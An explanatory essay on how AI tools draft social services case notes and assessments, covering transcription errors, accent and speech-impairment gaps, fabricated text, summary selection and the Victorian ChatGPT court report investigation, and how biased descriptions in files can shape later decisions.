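# AI Drafting of Social Services Case Notes and How to Test It for Biased Descriptions

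## What case notes are for and how AI drafts them

Social workers, child protection staff and housing officers keep a written file on every person or family they work with, and a growing number of them now use AI to draft the entries. The drafting software uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT. The model writes a draft from a recording of a home visit, a few typed lines or a stack of old records, and the worker reads, edits and saves it. Councils, the local authorities that run most social services in the United Kingdom, buy these tools mainly to cut paperwork. But officials who have never met a person also read the file to learn what that person is like, and some of them decide who gets care, who gets a home and whether a child stays with its parents.

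### The records and the decisions that rest on them

A case note is a dated entry that records a contact, an observation or a decision. After a visit, the social worker writes down who was there, what they said, what the home looked like and what happens next. Most notes are short, and there are a lot of them. The worker's manager and the colleague who takes over the case when the worker leaves both read them. The person in the file may read them too, sometimes decades later. In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, spoke about adults who ask to see their childhood files.

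An assessment is longer than a case note and has to reach a conclusion. A children's social worker assesses whether a child needs help or is at risk of serious harm. An adult social worker assesses which of a person's needs the council must meet, and a housing officer assesses whether a household is homeless and what help the council must give it. All three draw on conversations, earlier case notes and information from doctors, schools or the police.

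A chronology is a list of the significant events in someone's life, in date order, which a worker extracts from notes that may span years. It is meant to show patterns that are hard to see in single entries, such as a fourth unexplained injury or a run of evictions. A court report is the social worker's written evidence to a judge, for example when a council asks to take a child into care. The parents and their lawyers read it and can challenge it. Bad drafting does the most harm in court reports. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription tools was already affecting "the integrity of written documents" in family cases.

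In child welfare, the file informs decisions ranging from closing a referral to asking a court to remove a child. In adult care, it informs decisions about how many hours of help someone gets at home, whether they move into a care home, and whether that home may confine them if they lack the mental capacity to agree. Housing decisions also require judgement. English law has officers decide whether some applicants are "vulnerable" and whether they became homeless "intentionally". No tenancy agreement or payslip settles either question, so officers rely largely on descriptions.

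### Four kinds of drafting tool

Tools that record meetings are the most visible kind. Magic Notes, from the British social enterprise Beam, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. Microsoft's Copilot can also transcribe meetings, and the UK government's AI team has built Minute for councils. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, discusses all three as transcription tools but warns that the term may be increasingly inaccurate, since many such tools also summarise, write reports or support decisions. She adds that mistakes in a summary may be harder to spot than mistakes in a transcript, and may do more damage.

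A worker can also type or paste material into a general chatbot, with or without the employer's permission, as a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria did for a court report. The Scottish charity Iriss describes workshops in which 16 justice social workers tried ChatGPT on fictional cases. They particularly valued how quickly it turned a mass of information into tables and chronologies. Iriss also warns that public chatbots are not confidential and that using them for casework would break data protection law. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025) reports that one social worker found a chatbot very helpful for rewriting emails in a stern, softer or more empathetic tone, and for suggesting changes to analysis. The same request about a case note could change how a person comes across without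 changing any of the facts.

Other tools work on existing case files instead of new conversations. Rothera and Macdonald give examples from children's services in North Yorkshire, where one tool maps a child's family and contacts from the free text of case records. Another searches by meaning and can retrieve all the examples of neglect in a file, even where no worker used the word. This is useful to someone with a thousand pages to read before a hearing, but it also means that software, not the worker who was in the room, has classified a passage as neglect. Beam sells a similar add-on to Magic Notes. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026) describes a module that combines recordings, handwritten notes, uploaded files and pasted text into a complete assessment, including the assessments behind decisions to confine someone in a care home.

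Finally, suppliers of case management systems, the databases where councils keep their files, have started to build drafting into them. System C, which makes the Liquidlogic case system, offers a drafting tool called FormFlow. The Nordic software firm Tieto has added recording, transcription and draft summaries to its Lifecare system, and the Swedish municipality of Vänersborg is introducing these features in its services for individuals and families.

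One council may well have several of these tools at once. Suffolk County Council reported in a *Freedom of Information* response that it was piloting both Magic Notes and FormFlow while Copilot was available for general use. Anyone evaluating AI drafting in such a council first has to find out which tool produced which notes.

### One note, from recording to file

In December 2025, Newcastle City Council published a stage-by-stage account of how it uses Magic Notes in adult social care. The social worker first asks the person for spoken consent. If the person objects, she takes notes by hand instead, and the person's access to care does not change. Otherwise she records the conversation on a council device and the audio goes to Beam's servers, where speech recognition software transcribes it.

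Beam reports 98% accuracy for transcription, but a high average can include much worse results for a minority of speakers. Newcastle is therefore right to still list misrepresentation of people with strong accents or atypical language among its risks. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of the summary, which is the part that most readers of the file will see.

A language model from OpenAI writes that summary, following a prompt, or written instruction. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* tells residents that the prompts are built in, agreed by the council, and designed to extract the relevant parts of a conversation, depending on the kind of meeting. So the council and the supplier have settled part of what counts as relevant before the meeting starts. Often the model also has to fill in a template, which is a fixed set of headings. *What do the public think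 about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that in England these tools normally produce summaries of assessment meetings in standardised templates. A template with a heading for risks and none for strengths could skew every draft towards risks, whatever the model did.

Morgan told the CELCIS audience that he thinks of his council's tool, also Magic Notes, as "a Dictaphone and a typist", and that the council does not ask it to analyse anything. The comparison is fair for the transcript but works less well for the summary, because a typist does not choose which few minutes of an hour's talk to keep, or reword them.

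The worker then reads, corrects and approves the draft. Newcastle requires her to check the transcript and fix errors and omissions before she pastes the text into Eclipse, the council's case management system, where it becomes the official case note. Beam deletes the recording, transcript and summary within 120 days, but the council keeps the note for as long as its retention rules require. After 120 days, nobody can compare the note with the conversation unless the worker has also saved the transcript.

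The process varies from place to place. In Vänersborg, the draft appears inside the case system and workers choose what to transfer, so they do not need to paste between programs. They can also dictate their own notes instead of recording the meeting. Some English social workers do this too; one told Rothera and Macdonald about dictating the details of a visit on the drive to the next one. Dictation changes the source from which the draft is made. The model receives only the worker's account of what the client said, so checking the draft against its source cannot reveal what the worker left out.

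### How widely councils use them

Nobody has a full count of AI use in social services. In March 2026, the UK government asked for evidence on the subject in the Department for Education's *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), and said it had "limited information" on how practitioners use AI. Existing figures measure different things, and several come from the companies that sell the tools.

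According to Community Care, 85 UK councils were using Magic Notes in 2025. Roughly 200 councils in Great Britain run social services, so if all 85 were among them, that was about two in five. By January 2026 the tool had 65,000 users in more than 200 organisations, according to Social Enterprise UK's *Member updates*. That figure includes central government, health and employment services, so comparing it with the 85 councils doesn't show growth. FormFlow had reached 15 councils by about May 2026, according to its supplier, System C, in *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount*. In July, Potter (2026) reported in *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* that Lancashire County Council was deploying Microsoft's AI across its social care services.

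A council may buy a tool but not use it much. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and let them choose whether to use the tool, and nine or ten months into the rollout it had about 300 regular users. Newcastle's project covers up to 6,000 hours of recorded conversation a year, or around 115 hours a week across a whole adult care department.

Surveys have also asked individual workers about their use of AI, though the results are now old. Of the social workers who answered Rothera and Macdonald's survey in March 2025, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction. In answer to a separate question, 37 out of 155 (24%) said they had used generative AI without such direction. The respondents were volunteers, and people interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, which would raise both figures. Rothera and Macdonald still suspect that the second figure is too low,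 because social workers in their focus groups said colleagues can be reluctant to tell an employer. Later in 2025, Parker estimated that around a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe, based on a single poll that Community Care ran in June 2025.

More recent accounts give fewer numbers. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) draws on talks with suppliers and sector bodies and on an August 2026 meeting of 54 people, most of them from councils. They broadly agreed that AI was already in use in adult care, both through official tools and through what Lacey calls "shadow use". But the trade body techUK places AI in children's social care in an "early, exploratory phase", and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) notes that many care providers, the organisations that deliver care day to day, have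 not yet adopted any. I expect all of these accounts are true, since many councils are still running pilots and few of the trained staff in Dumfries and Galloway became regular users. Government advice came late in the process, with the Department for Education issuing *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), its non-statutory guidance for England, in November 2026.

These British figures can't be applied to child welfare agencies in the United States, Canada or Australia, which work under different laws and often buy from different suppliers. For Sweden, there is one example, the municipality of Vänersborg, but no national total. Vänersborg had finished a first pilot phase by December 2026 and plans to evaluate quality as more of its social workers start using the tool.

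### Characterization and factual error

Suppose that a mother, Ms Hall, misses an appointment on Tuesday and rings the same afternoon to explain that her bus never came. Here are two sentences that a draft might contain:

- Ms Hall missed two appointments.
- Ms Hall is reluctant to engage.

The first sentence is factually wrong. She missed one, and anybody with the office diary can prove it. The second contains no number, date or event to check against the diary, but it is more damaging because it gives the next reader a view of what Ms Hall is like that nothing in the episode supports. It is a characterization, which is wording that goes beyond reporting what someone said or saw and says what a person is like, how serious their situation is or who is to blame.

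An assessment needs characterizations because its purpose is to reach a judgement, and a characterization is acceptable when the source supports its wording. If Ms Hall had missed six appointments and told the worker to stop calling, "reluctant to engage" might be a fair summary. Characterization bias is a systematic tilt rather than a single unsupported sentence. The descriptions either depart from the sources in a consistent direction or differ between groups of people in the same situation, as when a tool writes "reluctant to engage" about mothers and "missed an appointment" about fathers who did the same thing.

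People who spoke to Lacey worried that the boundaries had become unclear between what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. The finished file presents all three in the same way, so a colleague who reads it later can't tell them apart. For example, "Ms Hall is reluctant to engage" might be her own admission, the model's guess from one missed bus, or the considered view of a social worker who has known her for years.

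## How an AI draft changes the description of a person

A drafting tool transcribes the conversation, identifies the speakers, selects what to keep, rewords it and sorts it under headings. Each step can change how a person is described, and the worker who opens the draft sees only the result. An invented case makes these changes easier to follow because the reader knows exactly what everyone said.

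### An invented visit to Ms Reed

In this made-up example, a social worker visits Ms Reed, who lives with her six-year-old son, Noah. Ms Reed's mother is also there. The social worker asks how the week has gone. "Not great," says Ms Reed. "I shouted at Noah on Monday, really shouted, because he ran into the road. I said sorry after." Her mother adds, "She drinks too much, if you ask me," and Ms Reed replies that she has one glass of wine on a Friday. Then the social worker asks about Noah's father, Darren. "He turned up on Saturday night," says Ms Reed. "He put his hand round my throat and said next time he'd finish it. I did ring the police. And I've told the school they're not to let him collect Noah."

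The drafting tool produces this, also invented:

> *Parenting capacity:* Ms Reed struggles to regulate her emotions with Noah. There are concerns about her alcohol use.
>
> *Risks:* There has been some recent conflict with Noah's father. Ms Reed contacted the police.

| In the conversation | In the draft | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother thinks she drinks too much. Ms Reed says she has one glass of wine on Fridays. | "There are concerns about her alcohol use." | Lost attribution | Selection, which kept the complaint but dropped the person who made it and the reply |
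| She shouted once, after Noah ran into the road, and apologised. | "Struggles to regulate her emotions" | Event turned into a trait | A template heading that called for a judgement, and professional vocabulary that supplied one |
| Darren put his hand round her throat and threatened to kill her. | "Some recent conflict" | Softened risk | Smoothing |
| She told the school not to let Darren collect Noah. | Nothing | Omitted strength | Selection, under a template with no heading for strengths |

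Each sentence of the draft has some basis in the conversation. Somebody does have a concern about alcohol, for example, so a worker who checked only for false statements might approve every sentence. But together the four changes make Ms Reed seem a worse parent, and Darren less dangerous, than the visit suggested. A manager who read only the draft could conclude that the main risk to Noah is his mother.

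The stage at which each change in the table happened is known only because the example is invented. To find where the wording changed in a real draft, someone would have to compare the recording with the transcript, and then the transcript with the draft.

### Misheard words

Speech recognition software identifies the sounds in a recording and predicts the most likely sequence of words to match them. When the sound is unclear, a wrong prediction often still reads as normal English, so the mistake is hard to notice.

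Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, took five minutes of speech from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, nine of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. They transcribed it with a version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recognition model, and corrected the transcripts by hand. They counted 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of the text. In 59% of the errors the software had replaced a word or phrase, and in another 37% it had dropped something.

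Nearly nine in ten of the replacements changed the meaning. About half made no sense, like "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, and a careful reader would probably notice those. The more worrying ones are the 26.5% that changed the meaning but read naturally and sounded like the original. There were about 210 of these in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute. One speaker's "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The same error in Ms Reed's case would turn "I did ring the police" into "I didn't ring the police". The software also swapped one pronoun for another 17 times in otherwise correct passages, as when "both of us" became "both of you". In a family case, a swap like that can change who is recorded as doing what to whom.

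Many of these errors would do no harm in a file, though some, such as "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that", might matter. The study had no comparison group with standard accents, so it can't show that the software transcribes other speakers more accurately. But the conditions favoured the software, because each man wore his own microphone in a quiet room and the researchers gave the software one voice at a time. It would probably make more errors on a home visit with a television on and a toddler in the room.

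Missing speech is harder to spot than wrong words, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. In one recording, the software left out eleven seconds of talk, or about fifty words. There were also 69 passages that the researchers couldn't make out. The software offered words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. Even the researchers, who were trained in phonetics, missed errors in their first rounds of correction.

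Developers usually summarise these errors as a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Every error counts equally. If someone says "I was at home", then "I was home" and "I was not at home" both score 25%, even though the second reverses the meaning. If Beam's figure of 98% accuracy means that two words in every hundred are wrong, an hour of talk at 150 words a minute would still contain about 180 wrong words, and the figure doesn't show whether a missing or added "not" is among them.

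### Whose speech comes out worse

Speech recognition systems also make more errors with some speakers than with others. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems, released between 2021 and 2025, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent the systems transcribed least accurately. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, between Southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. These gaps are worst cases by design, so they don't describe every minority accent.

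As newer models came out over the period, the gap shrank reliably in only two of the eight sets. One was the British and Irish set, but there the gap widened again with each of the latest releases, returning to the average of about 9 points in the newest system tested, from Meta. Metzger and colleagues also found that a new system could be much worse than an older one for a particular accent. A council told that the next version will fix the gap should therefore ask for results by accent, and ask again after each update.

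The evidence closest to council work comes from Scotland. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on real calls to a housing association in the south-east and an advice charity in the north-east, both of which summarise transcripts for their files. The word error rate was 22% for the housing association and 34% for the charity, compared with under 4% for volunteers from around the British Isles who read sentences aloud into a studio microphone.

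Accent explains only part of that difference. The calls were spontaneous conversation over phone and internet lines, and some of the "errors" were matters of style, such as "alright" for "all right". Whisper's developers may also have trained it on the studio recordings, which are public. But other errors changed the meaning, such as "email" where the caller had said "female". When the researchers trained the model further on 46 or 47 hours of each organisation's own calls, the error rates fell to 17% and 24%. So a supplier can reduce errors for a particular region if it has the recordings and permission to use them, but these are hard to get in social services.

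A language model can sometimes repair a bad transcript when it writes the summary, by guessing from context what a garbled word should have been. But *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), which tested voice assistants on spoken banking questions at the bank NatWest, found that errors on Scottish, Irish and Welsh accents carried through to the language model, which then gave wrong answers or none. The higher the word error rate, the less often the model took the right action (a correlation of −0.93). Banking questions are short, so each word matters. An hour's conversation has more repetition, so a single error may affect its summary less, unless the error is in the one sentence about the police.

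Some of the people social workers meet most often have speech that software handles badly for reasons other than accent. Dysarthria is difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech, and it can follow a stroke or come with cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services. The best got only 1% to 2% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but all eight got more than half wrong for severe dysarthria. The recordings came from just eight people, four of them with severe dysarthria, so the exact figures could easily change with a different group, but the contrast is so large that the conclusion probably wouldn't. A council therefore can't treat "people with speech impairments" as one group when it approves a tool.

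For people with memory problems, the gap looks smaller. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites earlier work in which word error rates ranged from 15% to 34% for older adults without impairment and from 23% to 34% for a mixed group with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. The ranges overlap, and the high error rates in both groups may be more striking than the difference between them.

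People also lower their voices, and in child protection they may do so when it matters most, with a partner in the next room. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that four live dictation systems left out between 26% and 32% of whispered words, while every other system in the test left out at most 3%. In at least one of the four, the researchers' audio setup caused the loss, not the recognition model, so two councils that buy the same model could get very different results. A tester can check for missing words in ten minutes by whispering to the system.

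### Text that nobody spoke

A transcript can also contain fabrication, which is content with no basis in the source. Most people in the field call it hallucination. It became widely known in 2024, when Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper transcripts contained unsupported text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that about 38% of those cases included something potentially harmful or misleading, and that the problem was worse in recordings with long pauses. It also cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40% of recordings with no speech.

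The problem hasn't gone away. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), most systems now in use run on Whisper, and developers have trained several newer models on its output, so its faults can spread. The paper also notes that long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. When someone stops to search for a word, the software can fill the silence with words they didn't say.

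Other systems also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark any transcribed text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven systems tested had invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. Those rates are far higher than a social worker should expect, because the researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed. Most of the inventions were short, and "okay", "yes" and "thank you" were among the most common. An invented "yes" rarely matters on an earnings call, but in the transcript of a home visit it could appear just after the social worker has asked a mother whether she agrees to a plan.

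A language model graded the inventions for severity and rated more than a quarter as contradicting or seriously changing the meaning, even in the better systems. Transcripts with good overall scores can still contain invented text. Barański and colleagues found it in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6%, and *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), which covers 20 models, warns that a low error rate can conceal dangerous inventions.

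On clear, continuous speech, mishearing is probably far more common than invention. Harrington and colleagues found only one error that resembled a hallucination among the 1,341 they recorded, a fifteen-word utterance that appeared twice, though they had chosen a version of Whisper built to reduce the problem. Invention is more likely during silence, noise and hesitation, and it can do great damage. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian charity, mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

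### Words under the wrong name

When several people talk, the software also has to work out who said what, so it groups stretches of speech that sound like the same voice. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports that eight systems, tested on clean recordings of meetings, assigned between 4% and 12% of the speaking time to the wrong person, or about two to seven minutes per hour of talk. The system with the lowest figure isn't clearly the best, because it also left more than a third of the speech without a speaker label, though this was partly due to how the researchers had to reconstruct its output.

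Attributing even a few seconds of speech to the wrong person can change how a draft describes someone. If a grandmother complains, "She drinks too much," and the software puts her words under the social worker's name, they read like a professional opinion. If the social worker asks Ms Reed, "So you lost your temper?" and the software puts the question under Ms Reed's name without the question mark, it reads like a confession. The words in both transcripts are correct, so a check on the words alone would miss both errors. Family visits seem hard for this kind of software, since relatives may sound alike and often talk over each other.

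### Selection, vocabulary and headings

Listening carefully to the recording could settle almost any dispute about the earlier steps. A summary is harder to check because it leaves out most of the conversation and there is no single correct version. An omission here means something missing from the draft that bears on a decision. For example, Ms Reed mentioned her call to the school in passing, in one sentence near the end. The call is the best evidence from the visit that she can protect her son, but software that picked out the most discussed topics would drop it, and so would a tired human.

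Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* argues that the equivalent tools in medicine, which record a consultation and write up the notes, work less like a stenographer than like another clinician in the room, who selects what to record and brings assumptions. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it concerns patients. What a tool selects could also differ according to the group a person belongs to, and detecting that would take a separate test.

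An AI draft can also change a description by rewording it in professional terms. These terms are useful because they are short, colleagues share them, and some match legal tests that the council has to apply. But many include a judgement that the everyday word does not. Replacing "shouted" with "struggles to regulate her emotions" turns a description of a sound into a description of a person, and implies that it happens repeatedly. Verbs of speech can also add a judgement. If Ms Reed said that she was assaulted, "disclosed" suggests that the assault happened, while "alleged" suggests doubt. A judgement that nobody stated in the source is an inference, and it is easy to miss when a single verb implies it.

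Template headings can also prompt inferences. Suppose the template for Ms Hall, who missed an appointment because her bus never came, has a box for "parental engagement". A worker can leave the box empty, but a model instructed to complete every section may write a sentence about her engagement based only on the missed appointment. Similarly, under the heading "Risks", a model may present a grandmother's daily visits as a worry about dependence, when they could also be a source of support.

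An AI draft can repeat descriptions from old records that nothing in the new conversation prompted. Where a tool combines a recording with uploaded files, as Beam's assessment module does, the model may copy "hostile to professionals" from a note written years ago into today's assessment. The original note had a date and an author, so a reader could see that one worker wrote it after one bad afternoon. The new draft may omit both, which makes the description look like something the current worker observed this week.

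No published study seems to isolate the effect of headings or carried-over labels, so nobody knows how often either one changes a real draft. Both effects are plausible and easy to test by running the same transcript through two templates, or with and without the old file, and comparing the drafts. Until somebody does that, a council should treat both as possible faults to look for, not as known ones.

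### The doll in the Victorian court report

The last kind of shift is smoothing, in which the draft makes danger sound mild. The best documented case involved a general chatbot rather than a recording tool. In about September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a young child. The parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against this child, and the court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders. The report was meant to help the court decide whether the child needed longer-term protection. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published its account a year later in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

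The court report mentioned that the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes. It later presented the same doll as a notable strength, citing the parents' provision of "age-appropriate toys" as evidence of their efforts to support the child's development. The child protection department told OVIC that the passage also reduced sexually violent behaviour to "alleged misconduct" and described the adults as caring and supportive.

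This example is useful because the crucial fact was in the same document. A checker who read one sentence at a time might have accepted that the doll was a toy and that the child had it at home. The error was in what the toy was taken as evidence of, and only someone who considered both passages together would see it. The worker missed it, and so did the team manager, who reviewed the report and signed it off before it went to court.

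About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read the report and suspected that it had been written with ChatGPT, because the risk assessment seemed inadequate and the language was odd. The department looked more closely and found long, ornate sentences with unusual linking words, American spellings, some sentences that made no sense, and terms that did not fit its training and guidelines. Some of the analysis was too simple and understated the possible long-term effects on the child. The department withdrew the report, gave the court a new one and told the people affected. OVIC found that the faults had not changed any decision the department or the court made about the child.

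The report's ornate style revealed the use of AI. This is not reassuring, because someone using a newer model, or just asking for plain Australian English, could produce the same misjudgement without that style.

#### The prompts that nobody saw

Neither the department nor OVIC saw what the worker typed. Users can see their own history in ChatGPT, but an employer's browsing logs show only that someone visited the site. The worker resigned, which limited what the department could ask. In an interview, the worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, for instance by turning dot points into full paragraphs, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names. People's names appeared often in the suspect passages, and removing and reinserting them would have taken up the time the worker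 wanted to save. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them the tool.

This limits what the case can show about AI. OVIC believes that ChatGPT received information about the case, failed to understand the context, and turned a sign of danger into a strength. That may well be right. But the worker could also have typed a short list of the family's strengths, with "toys" among them and no mention of the father's behaviour, and asked for a paragraph. ChatGPT would then have written up a misleading list more or less faithfully. A better model might fix the first problem but would do little about the second. Nobody can tell how much the worker edited the text afterwards, either. And because the worker used ChatGPT as it stood in 2023, the case can't provide an error rate for the tools that councils use now.

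#### The wider review

The worker admitted using ChatGPT for other work, including case notes, letters and two court reports, so the department had senior staff review all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of those cases, across court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments.

The figure of 100 could be too high or too low. The department already had concerns about the quality of the unit's work, and reviewers often couldn't tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice. Sometimes two reviewers disagreed about the same case. They would also have missed any AI text that read like an ordinary note. According to the reviewers, none of the other cases appeared to affect the assessment of risk as badly as the doll passage, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine samples.

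The extracts that OVIC published show more than one kind of shift. One praises a mother's "genuine care and unwavering dedication", which is another example of smoothing. Another starts by reporting what a mother said about getting on well with the children's father. Its next sentence reads, "They effectively communicate to provide the necessary support for the children." This states the mother's opinion of the relationship as fact and drops the attribution, much as the draft about Ms Reed did.

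A third extract emphasises problems instead of softening them. It describes a family home with empty pizza boxes, overflowing "trash cans", mildew on the bathroom walls and a musty smell, and concludes that cleaning had "taken a backseat in this chaotic household". The worker may have seen all of this, or perhaps the worker typed only "house messy" and the model filled in the rest from other descriptions of messy houses. A reader can't tell which from the text alone, and a parent would find it hard to dispute details such as the pizza boxes. An evaluator who looked only for softened risks would miss this kind of draft.

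#### The findings and the order

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. At the time of the incident, the department had general policies on technology and privacy, but no rules about tools like ChatGPT, no training on them for ordinary staff and no technical block on access. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

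By then the department had issued guidance telling staff not to enter client information into AI tools. OVIC thought the guidance broadly sound but not enough for child protection, where the possible harm was too great and the department couldn't see what its staff were doing. In September 2024 OVIC issued a compliance notice, a legal order that required the department to tell child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools for their work. The department also had to block fifteen named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, keep Microsoft 365 Copilot away from those staff, scan for similar new tools, and report to OVIC every six months. The blocks had to be in place by 5 November 2024 and stay until 5 November 2026, although the department could apply to lift them earlier if it had strong evidence that its controls had improved.

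The department accepted the breaches but called the incident isolated, and said that OVIC had not found any staff using AI to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had. The Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records an exchange from that October in which an opposition member asked the minister, Lizzie Blandthorn, to guarantee that the department had identified every document that staff might have drafted with AI. Blandthorn answered that the department was carrying out OVIC's recommendations, but did not give the guarantee. Probably nobody could have given it, considering the trouble that the reviewers had with 796 cases.

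OVIC has since replaced its early statement on ChatGPT with broader guidance for the whole public sector, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026). The 2024 order did not name any specialist recording tools like those British councils buy, but its instruction to staff covered any web-based AI text tool, which seems broad enough to have ruled out Magic Notes.

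## How a description in a file influences later decisions

In Victoria, a lawyer noticed the faulty court report within about a week, and the department replaced it. Most case notes never get that kind of scrutiny. They stay in the file, and a social worker who opens it three years later may know nothing else about the family.

Suppose the draft case note for the day Ms Hall's bus never came calls her "reluctant to engage", and a busy worker approves it. In the spring, a colleague copies the phrase into a chronology. A new social worker reads the chronology, expects trouble, and arrives unannounced with a list of formal questions. Ms Hall, who doesn't know why, gives short answers and asks the worker to leave. The worker then accurately records that Ms Hall was guarded and ended the visit early. Anyone who reads the file after that will see two workers who seem to have reached the same view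 independently.

This process has five steps: a phrase enters the file, someone copies it forward, it affects how the next worker reads the file, that worker treats the person differently, and the person's reaction produces a record that seems to confirm the phrase. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence could still be rare. If each step independently had a 50% chance of happening, all five would happen about one time in thirty. But harm doesn't require all five. A manager who reads the phrase once and believes it can turn down a request for help the same day.

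### Labelling theory

Sociologists have long argued that a description can help to produce the behaviour it describes. In 1951 Edwin Lemert distinguished primary deviance, an initial act of rule-breaking, from secondary deviance, in which someone comes to see themselves as a rule-breaker and behaves accordingly. Howard Becker gave labelling theory its best-known form in *Outsiders* (1963). He argued that an act becomes deviant only when other people apply a rule to it and get the label accepted.

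A label can affect a person by changing how they see themselves or how other people treat them. In casework the second effect probably matters more, because Ms Hall may never see the note. Being described as uncooperative can still affect her case if the social worker believes it.

Labelling theory doesn't imply that labels are usually false. It also explains poorly why people start doing harmful things, since some parents hurt their children regardless of what anyone writes about them.

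### How social workers settle on a view

Becker wrote about marijuana users and dance musicians. In *Language Practices in Social Work* (2006), Hall, Slembrouck and Sarangi closely analysed interviews, home visits, case conferences and case notes to study how child welfare professionals categorise people. In a review of the book, Ridge (2006) describes their worry that social workers do this very easily, sometimes after only a few hours of contact, and that the category may then survive evidence against it. The discussion at one child protection conference was more about what sort of person the mother was than about the nature of the abuse. Hall and his co-authors also wanted readers to be more suspicious of the word "concern", which was so damaging in the invented draft about Ms Reed.

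They point out that workers write case notes for "future but unknown purposes". A worker who types "reluctant to engage" may only mean it as a reminder to ring again, but a colleague may later quote it to a judge.

Close readings like these show how a description can influence later decisions, but not how often it does. *Story building and narrative in social workers case talk* (Gregory, 2023) is a somewhat larger study of four teams in two English councils, based on 22 interviews, 17 recordings of supervision sessions and 21 observations of everyday talk about cases. Gregory describes a story that starts as an initial formulation, develops as colleagues discuss it, and ends as an adopted account. Workers test and weigh information along the way, so the account they adopt may differ from the initial formulation. But a drafting tool can put that formulation into polished writing within minutes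 of a visit, before the worker has talked to anyone, and this might make it more likely to be adopted.

#### Munro's 45 inquiries

The strongest evidence that first judgements persist comes from an old study, *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (Munro, 1999), which analysed 45 British inquiry reports published between 1973 and 1994, nearly all of them about children who had died or come to serious harm. The inquiries' most persistent criticism was that professionals were slow to change their minds. In fourteen cases they never assessed the family as dangerous despite repeated allegations, and in eleven of those the inquiry faulted the social workers for failing to review their first assessment, not for the assessment itself.

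This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The clearest example in Munro's study is how social workers judged what children said, which ten reports discussed in detail. Social workers believed all seven children who denied abuse or went along with their parents' story of an accident, and none of the three who said that someone was abusing them. With hindsight, the three were telling the truth and at least six of the seven were not. Each time, the workers accepted the version that fitted their existing view of the family.

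In most of these cases the description that stuck was reassuring, partly because Munro's sample came from inquiries, which governments and councils mostly hold when a child has died and seldom when a worker has wrongly suspected a parent for years. Munro also cites a study of 120 case conferences that found bias in both directions. Professionals who were already worried about a boy called David overreacted to a new suspicion of sexual abuse. Those who believed that a girl called Jenny was safe in her foster home did nothing to protect her after she said that her brother was abusing her.

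Munro also found that in eight cases social workers hadn't looked at their own files, which counts against the story about Ms Hall. One missed that the child was on the register of children at risk. People at case conferences also paid more attention to what someone told them in the room than to written reports. So at least in the days of paper files, a damaging phrase might have had no effect because nobody read it. Software that summarises a thick file in seconds would make the worker more likely to see what it contains, including old insults as well as old injuries.

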